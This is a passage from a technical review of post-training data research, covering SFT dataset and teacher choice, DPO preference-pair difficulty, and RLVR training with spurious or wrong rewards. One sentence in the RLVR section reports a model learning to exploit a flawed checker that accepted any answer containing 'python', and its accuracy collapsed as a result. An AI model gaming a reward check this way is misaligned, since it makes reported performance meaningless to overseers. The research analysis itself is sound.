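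The five patterns don't give that conclusion enough support. A table with 12 columns has at most 12 patterns, and several of the benchmarks overlap. Three are broad exams in English, Chinese and Japanese, two test mathematics and two test coding. The result may mostly show that scores on similar benchmarks rise and fall together. Comparing the models directly is more informative, and their overall tendencies were similar, especially within a model family. Alpaca and UltraChat generally raised scores, the mathematics datasets raised mathematics scores, and FLAN lowered scores on most benchmarks.

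The models differed in which datasets complement each other. For each model, Harada and colleagues correlated every pair of datasets by their gains across the benchmarks. Highly correlated datasets improve the same skills and may be redundant, while datasets with a low correlation may complement each other. These correlations varied significantly more between models than the equivalent correlations between benchmarks did. A pair of datasets that looked complementary on one model could look neutral or conflicting on another.

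Some of that variation could be noise, since each correlation uses only 12 benchmarks. The correlations also come from models trained on one dataset each, so they are only indirect evidence of which datasets would combine well in a mixture.

LIMA's carefully chosen examples helped less than random samples of the same size from Alpaca or UltraChat. This is evidence against using LIMA as general-purpose training data, but weaker evidence against using it as chat data, because only two of the 12 benchmarks test open-ended chat. The training settings may also have mattered, since Moon and colleagues had found that they can decide whether LIMA beats a subset of Alpaca. Harada and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings, but only on Llama 3 8B, and then used the same settings for every base model.

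### Perplexity as a measure of fit

The best predictor of a dataset's gains in this experiment was its perplexity under the base model. For a response $y$ with $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t)\Big)$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after reading everything before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10.

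Datasets with lower perplexity brought larger gains for many models and benchmarks. The average length of the examples was a weaker predictor, and similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark hardly predicted gains (a correlation of 0.11). Similarity had worked well for RDS+, but RDS+ picks individual examples from a huge pool, which is a different problem from choosing among ten finished datasets.

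Perplexity would support the view that good data depends on the model only if it predicted different best datasets for different models. It is an attractive measure of fit because the same text can have a low perplexity under one model and a high one under another. But a dataset of plain, conventional text may have low perplexity under all of them, and then perplexity would measure general quality instead of fit. Three of the ten datasets also come from FLAN, and they did badly on most benchmarks. If FLAN's short answers have high perplexity, those three datasets could produce much of the relationship between perplexity and performance.

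### Matching teachers to students

Changing only the responses gives a cleaner test of fit. Xu and colleagues compared teachers this way, giving each the same 100,000 instructions. The table shows the results for five of the teachers. Each score is the average of two win rates, in percent, from chat benchmarks judged by an AI.

| Student (base model) | Gemma 2 2B teacher | Gemma 2 9B teacher | Gemma 2 27B teacher | Qwen2.5 3B teacher | Qwen2.5 72B teacher |
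|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.9 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.7 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 10.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 30.3 |

Which of the two smallest teachers is better depends on the student. The Gemma 2 2B student scores 12.9 when trained on the Gemma 2 2B teacher's answers and 6.7 when trained on the Qwen2.5 3B teacher's. The Qwen2.5 3B student scores 19.8 with the Qwen teacher's answers and 10.7 with the Gemma teacher's. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because when Xu and colleagues trained one student on four different samples of 80,000 instructions, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.4.

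In both cases the best teacher is the version of the student that its developer had already post-trained. Nobody would need to do this in practice, since anyone who has the post-trained model can use it directly. But it shows that a teacher's fit with the student can matter more than its strength, since each of these students did better with this small teacher than with Qwen2.5 72B.

The other four students came from different families or generations, and largely the same teachers worked well for them. All four did better with Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 72B than with either of the smallest teachers.

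The results fit less well with the idea that a large teacher's answers are too advanced for a small student. If they were, the larger teacher's disadvantage should be greatest for the smallest students and shrink steadily as students grow. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for four of the six students. The exceptions were the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and both differences were under one point.

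Xu and colleagues combined quality and fit in one score, the compatibility-adjusted reward:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average reward that a separate reward model gives to a teacher's responses, $L$ is the student's average loss on them before training, and $\beta$, which they set to 3, controls how much the loss counts. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) In an invented example, a teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5 gets a CAR of 4.0. A teacher whose responses are better but less likely under the student, with a reward of 11 and a loss of 0.8, gets only 3.2.

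CAR predicted the ranking of the teachers well, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.89 across the five main students. But the reward alone, which doesn't depend on the student, reached 0.87. With a weaker reward model, the average was 0.80 with or without the student's loss. The student's perplexity alone averaged only 0.43 and was about zero for Qwen2.5 3B. Most of what made a teacher good therefore seems to be the same for every student, though fit clearly matters for closely related models.

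The reward may also reflect AI judges' preferences as much as what helps a student. In a separate comparison, the Minitron student scored 5.7 when trained on responses from GPT-4 and 16.2 when trained on those from Qwen2.5 72B. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judges favored longer ones.

### Long solutions and small models

Scores on mathematics problems don't depend on a judge's taste. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models, all already post-trained by their developers, on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. One experiment compared long solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which often revisits a step, with short ones by Qwen2.5 32B. Another compared solutions by a small teacher, Qwen2.5 3B, with those by a large one, Qwen2.5 72B. The scores are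 averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
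| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

Short solutions were better for every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and long solutions were better for every larger one. Some of the differences are tiny. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gap is smaller than the 0.7 points that one more correct answer on AIME 2024 would add to the five-benchmark average. But noise alone is unlikely to produce a consistent split by size across all ten students in two model families.

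One flaw in the design is that Li and colleagues used LoRA with a higher learning rate for students above 14 billion parameters and full fine-tuning for smaller ones. This difference can't explain the flip, which happens between 3 and 8 billion parameters, where all the students were fully fine-tuned. But it could have exaggerated or hidden part of the advantage of long solutions for the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students.

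The effect of the teacher's size is less clear. The small teacher was better only for the three students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. The large teacher was better in the other seven cases, but in two of them by half a point or less.

Model size may be a proxy for knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues found that long solutions did much less damage to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics than to the general model of the same size. They suspect that small student models struggle because they know too little about the subject. If so, the size at which long solutions start to help will change as developers train small models on better data, and "use short solutions below 3 billion parameters" would be a poor rule.

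Long solutions still helped a small model when mixed with short ones. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on one part long solutions to four parts short, it scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. An example's value to this model depended on what else was in the dataset, so scoring each example in isolation could not have identified the best mixture.

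### Choosing responses for one model

GRAPE, which keeps the response to which the target model assigns the highest probability, beat training on answers from Llama 3.1 405B by up to 13.8 points. The gap was much smaller for two of the four models Zhang and colleagues tested. The scores below are averages over coding and mathematics tests.

| Training responses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
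| The original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| All from Llama 3.1 405B | 32.7 | 38.8 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| Chosen by GRAPE | 36.3 | 41.5 |

GRAPE scored 3.6 points higher on Mistral and 2.7 points higher on Llama. Tripling the number of responses lowered Llama's scores, mostly on competition problems that the model had to solve by writing a program, where its score fell from 31.0 with the original data to 11.2.

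None of these comparisons involved training one model on the responses that GRAPE chose for another, which would be the natural test of whether the best data differs between models. If Llama did just as well on the responses chosen for Mistral, GRAPE would be finding clear, conventional answers that suit every model. The results for small Gemma and Qwen teachers come closer to such a test, because each student did better with the answers that suited it than with those that suited the other.

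Zhang and colleagues also applied GRAPE to existing data from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 projects, which together contained about 1.03 million responses to 350,000 instructions. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 3.5% higher than the SFT model from Tülu 3, with a third of the data and half as many epochs. Here too, fit may not explain the whole gain. The pool included winning responses from preference datasets, so some of the answers may have been better to begin with.

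The SFT studies support a limited version of the relative view. Good answers help most models, and a dataset that does well on several unrelated base models is a reasonable first choice for another. The exceptions are partly predictable. Very small models can do worse when trained on long solutions, and a model can gain a lot from answers written by a closely related model.

### The reward gap in a preference pair

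Advice about preference data conflicts more sharply. Some researchers recommend pairs in which the two responses are hard to tell apart, and others recommend pairs with an obvious winner. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measure difficulty with the quantity inside the logistic function of the DPO loss:

$$\text{gap} = \beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,], \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

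As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Here $p$ is a model that has already had preference training, and $p_0$ is the same model before that training. The gap is large if preference training made the preferred response much more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose preference training raised the log probability of the preferred response from −120 to −112 and lowered that of the rejected response from −100 to −104. Then $g(y_w) = 8$ and $g(y_l) = -4$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is $0.1 \times (8 + 4) = 1.2$.

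In DPO, the size of a pair's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which is 0.23 here. The next table keeps $g(y_w)$ at 8 and changes only the rejected response.

| $g(y_l)$ | Gap | Weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-\text{gap})$ |
|---|---|---|
| −32 | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| −4 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 28 | −2.0 | 0.88 |

A model will learn almost nothing from a pair on which it already has a gap of 4, so Qi and colleagues keep the 10% of the dataset with the smallest gaps.

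This argument has two problems. First, the gaps come from the model that selects the pairs, but a different model is trained on them. Second, the new model is identical to its reference copy at the start of DPO, so its gap is zero and its weight is 0.5 on every pair. The selected pairs will have larger gradients only if the same pairs later become hard for the new model.

The argument also depends on gaps being positive, but the selection rule takes the lowest values first, including negative ones. A negative gap means the selecting model prefers the response marked as worse. The model may have misjudged a subtle case, or the label may be wrong.

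Even so, the method worked fairly well. Qi and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama SFT model on a tenth of each of four datasets. They compared their method with several others, including SDPO, which they describe as favoring pairs with a large margin and low uncertainty in the reward model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | SDPO, 10% | All pairs |
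|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

Small-gap pairs beat random ones on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points, but there were no repeat runs to show how much the scores might vary. The comparison with the full dataset is weaker evidence for choosing small-gap pairs than it seems, because on Skywork a random tenth of the data also beat the full set.

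In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma 2 2B. On Skywork, hard (small-gap) pairs gave higher overall accuracy than random ones (75.9% against 71.9%). But on reasoning questions they gave 61.4%, slightly less than random pairs and far less than the 83.5% from the full dataset.

### The case for large margins

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, reach the opposite recommendation by mathematics. They call a pair's margin large when the true rewards of the two responses differ a lot and the model in training also separates them strongly, in the same direction. They then derive an upper limit on how large the gradient can remain after a given number of updates. One term of that limit is proportional to

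$$1 + \mu\gamma c_0$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of possible pairs that have large, consistent margins, $\mu$ is how often training samples them relative to uniform sampling, and $c_0$ is a negative number between −1 and 0. If $\gamma = 0.2$ and $c_0 = -0.8$, uniform sampling ($\mu = 1$) gives 0.84. Sampling these pairs three times as often gives 0.52, a lower limit, so DPO should converge faster.

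The theorem as printed requires $\mu < 1$, which would mean sampling large-margin pairs less often than uniform sampling does. That would raise the limit, so the recommendation follows only if $\mu$ can exceed 1.

Faster convergence also doesn't necessarily produce a better assistant. Pairs that a model already orders confidently have small gradients. Su and colleagues treat small gradients as a sign that training is nearing convergence, while Qi and colleagues treat them as a sign that the model has little left to learn from the pair. Both can be right. Their advice conflicts largely because they want different things from the data, and the theory doesn't predict win rates.

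### Pairs that are too hard

A third position is that examples too hard for a model's capacity hurt it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, which proposed SDPO. SDPO never beat random selection in the table above, but that doesn't refute the argument. A method could avoid the hardest pairs and still train on moderately hard ones, whereas SDPO may have kept only the easiest because it was limited to a tenth of the data.

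Another result from Qi and colleagues is compatible with a limit on useful difficulty. They trained reward models on different shares of SHP, taking the pairs with the smallest gaps first. Accuracy was 62.8% with the hardest 5% of pairs, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15% and 70.1% with all of them. The hardest 5% may have done worse because it contained too many pairs that were too hard or wrongly labeled, or just because it was too small. Training on a random 5% would have helped to separate these explanations, but they report a random baseline only at 10%.

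Wrong labels are a serious possibility. In an audit of five open preference datasets, Djuhera and colleagues scored both responses in every pair with a separate reward model. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, it agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, and some pairs are close to ties, so not every disagreement is a wrong label. But if a selecting model disagrees with the labels about as often, it could disagree with the label on every pair in the tenth with the smallest gaps.

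Djuhera and colleagues did the reverse and removed the pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model's scores. They also required well-written prompts and fairly high rewards for the preferred responses. They then combined the remaining pairs from the five datasets into a mixture of 170,000. Compared with TuluDPO, this mixture raised the average score of six models and lowered that of two, SmolLM3 3B and SmolLM2 1.7B. After they added 17,000 more mathematics and coding pairs, the mixture beat TuluDPO on all eight models. Because they changed the sources, tasks and labels together, the improvement doesn't show whether removing the conflicting pairs helped.

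The audit also shows that the same preference data can affect two models very differently. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same SFT dataset, then trained both on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks. Both improved at coding. But Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1, while Qwen's rose from 59.2 to 59.6. Llama's average over all 14 benchmarks rose by 0.1 points and Qwen's by 1.6.

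Model capacity could still explain part of the disagreement about difficulty, but these experiments don't test it. Qi and colleagues repeated their selection with models from three families and got similar reward-model accuracies, between 74.9% and 75.9%, which suggests different models largely agree about which pairs are useful. But the model trained on those pairs was always Gemma 2 2B. To test capacity, researchers would first check the labels, then sort the pairs into several ranges of difficulty and train small and large models from one family on equal numbers of pairs from each range. If capacity matters, larger models should learn best from harder pairs.

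## Whether reinforcement learning can use wrong answers

Preference data can improve a model even when many of its labels are doubtful. In June 2025, an experiment on a Qwen model suggested that RLVR hardly needs correct answers either. This was surprising because wrong answers should do more harm in RLVR, where they make the automatic check reward mistakes and reject correct work. Researchers have argued about the cause of the result ever since, and the original labels also turned out to be flawed.

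### The original result

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. They varied only the rule that decides whether an attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| An attempt gets a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
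| its answer matches a wrong label | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" defines a reward as "spurious" if it has little, no or even negative correlation with correctness. To get wrong labels, the paper takes the model's most common answer to each problem and keeps only the problems where that answer is wrong.

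Wrong labels also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. The gains also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct answers and 10.2 with either wrong labels or rewards assigned by coin toss. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

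Shao and colleagues presented their results as a warning, not as a recommendation to train on wrong answers. They pointed out that many papers on RLVR had tested their methods only or mainly on Qwen models, where almost any reward seemed to work. When they tried two of these methods on other model families, the gains usually disappeared. One of the methods, training on a single problem, had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26 points.

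### Habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues suspected that training only made the model write Python code more often, a habit that already helped it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training with spurious rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more.

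Two experiments tested this explanation. The first made untrained models begin every answer with a sentence saying they would use Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's by 21.6. The second trained with spurious rewards but gave no reward to any attempt that contained Python. The reward for boxed answers then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but wrong labels still helped as much as before on MATH500 and helped less on harder tests. More frequent use of code therefore explains the gain from boxed answers well, but only partly explains the gain from wrong labels.

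The same test had the opposite effect on an OLMo 2 SFT model, which writes code in almost every answer and scores lower when it does. Wrong labels alone lowered its score, but combining them with the ban on Python raised it by 5.5 points. Whether the effect was positive or negative depended on whether training strengthened a good habit or a bad one.

Some of the gain may not have required training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the same team, reports that adding an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as the gain from coin tosses. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several papers, including this one, for using this kind of baseline. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

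### Memorized test questions

Qwen might also have seen the test questions in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, July 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any question exactly. This is strong evidence that MATH500 questions were in Qwen's pretraining data.

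Evidence that a model memorized problems doesn't prove that memorization caused its gains from spurious rewards. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards and wrong labels produced small, unstable gains or none, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

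This supports the contamination explanation, but the experiment also changed the type of problem and the reward. The model trained on long calculations instead of competition questions, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers because the model rarely got every decimal right. Spurious rewards may have failed partly because Qwen had no useful habit to strengthen on this kind of problem.

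In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the model. During training with wrong labels, Qwen's perplexity on MATH500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They interpret the Qwen result as the model learning a shortcut from a question to a stored answer while getting worse at predicting text in general.

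They then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the new correct answers. They traced the shortcut to layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered the score on contaminated questions. Llama showed no such pattern.

However, they treated every question that changed from wrong to correct during training as a memorized one. The model could have started solving some of those questions by better reasoning, so this assumes part of what they wanted to show. They also report that MinervaMath had one of the two largest changes in score under spurious rewards. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each MinervaMath question, it completed only 0.4% of the questions exactly. The model could have memorized answers without memorizing the exact wording of the questions, but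 this result makes it hard to attribute the large change on MinervaMath to contamination with any confidence.

### Clipping and model strength

Neither habits nor memorization explains how random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so under random rewards every attempt has an expected advantage of zero. Even when many attempts are correct, GRPO penalizes the correct ones as often as it reinforces them.

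Clipping may be one source of a consistent push. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set limit. With the usual limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.5 when the model generated the attempt gets no further upward push above 0.6, but it can still be pushed down. Below 0.4, it can be pushed up but not further down. A token that started at 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can affect it. Below that limit, the average push is upward. Clipping should therefore favor tokens that already had a high probability, whether they belong to a habit or to a memorized answer.

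Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards when they turned clipping off, though some unclipped runs did well by chance. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they made clipping their main explanation and wrote that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, December 2025) had reported nearly the opposite. In its runs, random rewards often improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B without clipping, and adding clipping could make the model worse. The paper also calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected only about 0.1% of tokens. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the signal from random rewards tends to cancel out over many updates, while a small but consistent effect from clipping would not. Both teams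 saw large gains in some runs without clipping, so clipping can't be the only cause.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. Suppose that $n_c$ of the $G$ attempts at a problem are correct. They define the damage from random rewards as the advantage that correct attempts would have received in total under correct rewards, minus what they actually receive (before dividing by the standard deviation). On average, this is

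$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 attempts, the damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. This can explain why training is more stable for a model that is usually right, but it doesn't explain why the model improves. The damage equals the advantage that correct attempts would have received under correct rewards, so random rewards remove all of that advantage on average. The damage is also 1.75 for a weak model with only 2 correct attempts. Chen and colleagues add that rewarded mistakes cause a smaller share of the damage in a stronger model, but this also reduces harm without explaining the improvement.

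Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the formula. They used random rewards to train a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had already trained on solutions from R1. Without clipping, its MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, before the run broke down. The score also rose with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. These results show that random rewards can improve models other than Qwen, and that a possibly contaminated model won't necessarily improve. They can't show that contamination is irrelevant, because Chen and colleagues write that both the Llama base model and R1 show signs of contamination on MATH500.

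### Identical attempts, different results

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues separated a model's own properties from the quality of the attempts it trains on. They used two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterward, when it had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective mixture. They saved each checkpoint's attempts at synthetic school mathematics problems, assigned the attempts random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same attempts with the same rewards. Each row summarizes 16 runs.

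| Checkpoint that wrote the attempts | Checkpoint trained on them | Starting accuracy (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of attempts. The number of correct attempts that happened to be rewarded can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. Contamination is also an unlikely cause, since the problems were synthetic.

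The averages depend heavily on luck. With the earlier checkpoint's attempts, one run raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The comparison using the later checkpoint's attempts is better evidence because its advantage doesn't depend on a single run.

Ordinary GRPO, in which the model generates new attempts as it trains, gave equally erratic results. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage of OLMo 2's training, random rewards changed average accuracy by between −11.8 and +26.8 points, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three of them. With correct rewards, even the checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points.

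Mao and colleagues argue that random-reward training can bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses, if the prompt points to the right task. In one test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% when the prompt still told it to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% when the whole prompt was random. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the effect of spurious rewards also depends on the mix of prompts used in training.

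No single explanation fits all of these results. Contamination probably accounts for much of Qwen's gain on MATH500, but not for OLMo's gains on synthetic problems. The idea that training brings out abilities the model already had but wasn't using covers both, though it doesn't explain how random updates would bring them out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in RLVR rewards, lists the mechanism as an open question.

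### Rechecking the wrong labels

Researchers can test the practical claim that wrong labels are nearly as good as correct ones without settling the mechanism. In March 2026, Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the original "wrong" labels and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software did not recognize a correct answer written in a different notation.

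They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem and removed labels that matched any of them, using GPT-5 to find matches the software had missed. They refined the GPT-5 step by checking its decisions by hand, and found no errors in a final sample of 100. In total, they removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with these labels than with correct ones. The difference was 9.0 points on MATH500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, an easier competition. A reward for boxing any answer worked as well as the wrong labels or better. Random whole numbers as labels were worse still and left the model below its starting score. (These are different from coin-toss rewards, which Zhu and Kang didn't retest.)

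The gap on MATH500 had been 5.0 points in the original experiment, so it grew by 4 points. Removing the correct labels probably explains only part of that. When Zhu and Kang mixed correct and wrong labels, the average drop in benchmark scores grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. At that rate, replacing the 16% of labels that were still correct should lower the average score by about 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang's learning rate was also ten times the one Chen and colleagues used to follow the original set-up, which could explain some of the rest. Training on the original labels with the new settings would separate the two causes.

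Either way, the claim that training on wrong labels works nearly as well as training on correct ones no longer holds. Training on wrong labels can still raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score when it gets one attempt per problem. But when the model gets several attempts and needs only one to succeed, it scores up to 6.1 points lower than before training. With correct labels, it solves more problems than before training, however many attempts it gets.

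These wrong labels may be especially harmful because they are the wrong answers the model already gives most often. The model earned 149% more reward on average with them than with correct labels, so training did little to push it toward other answers. It became more certain of its answers and wrote shorter solutions, averaging 932 tokens on AIME, compared with 1,343 after training on correct labels.

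Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO and found that none made up for having half the labels wrong. The variants correct for known error rates, skip uninformative groups of attempts, or change the clipping. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same labels, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels.

### Human errors in database queries

People make different labeling errors than models do, so Zhu and Kang also tested BIRD, a dataset with human mistakes that pairs questions about databases with queries that should retrieve the answers. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and found that 372 needed correction. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on questions whose errors other people had already fixed.

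All five models scored higher with the corrected data, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The models came from four developers: DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3. The result is one of the clearest cases of a data lesson holding across models. It is also more useful to most developers than the result with entirely wrong labels, because few would deliberately train on such labels, but many use datasets like BIRD without checking them.

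### Random errors and consistent ones

Other studies have found that RLVR tolerates a surprising amount of noise. Gupta and Joshi explain most of the disagreement by the kind of error. If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, and these errors are otherwise random, the training signal shrinks by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Flipping 40% of rewards at random gives $J = 1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The signal is weak but still points toward correct answers, so the main effect should be slower training. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, $J$ is zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

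The formula doesn't apply to labels that repeat the model's own mistakes, because those errors consistently favor particular wrong answers. It also doesn't apply when the model can learn to trigger an error. In another study in the survey, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The share of wrong rewards therefore doesn't predict the harm well unless one also knows how the errors arise.

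Tolerance of random errors also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped, although the formula predicts that this would only slow learning. Such differences are easy to miss because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

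## Whether the value of varied data depends on the training method

Another common data lesson is that varied data helps a model generalize to problems unlike those in its training data. This lesson is hard to test across methods because in SFT all the variety comes from the dataset, while in reinforcement learning (RL) some of it comes from the model's several attempts at each prompt.

### Prompts, tasks and solution methods

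A dataset can have varied prompts, tasks or solution methods, and variety in one doesn't guarantee variety in the others. For example, it can contain a thousand puzzles of one type, each with different instructions, or many kinds of mathematics problems that are all solved with algebra.

| What varies | Example | One measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One puzzle calls its moves "up" and "down", another calls them "1" and "2" | Number of different instructions for the same task |
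| Tasks | Algebra, geometry and probability problems | Number of different skills, or combinations of skills, that the problems require |
| Solution methods | One solution uses factoring, another uses substitution | Number of different methods across all the solutions |

Researchers often use a language model to label the data. *SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) used one to tag each mathematics problem with up to three of 100 skills. Suppose two problems need algebra and factoring, and a third needs algebra and counting. Together they cover three skills and two combinations of skills. The number of combinations is more useful for comparing large datasets, because almost any large set will include most of the 100 skills.

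Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, measured the variety of solutions by having Qwen3 32B name the methods in each one. Merging similar labels left 138 methods, such as modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead counts the different final answers a model gives. This needs no labeling model, but it doesn't distinguish methods that reach the same answer, and it counts wrong answers too.

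### Varied tasks and problems in SFT

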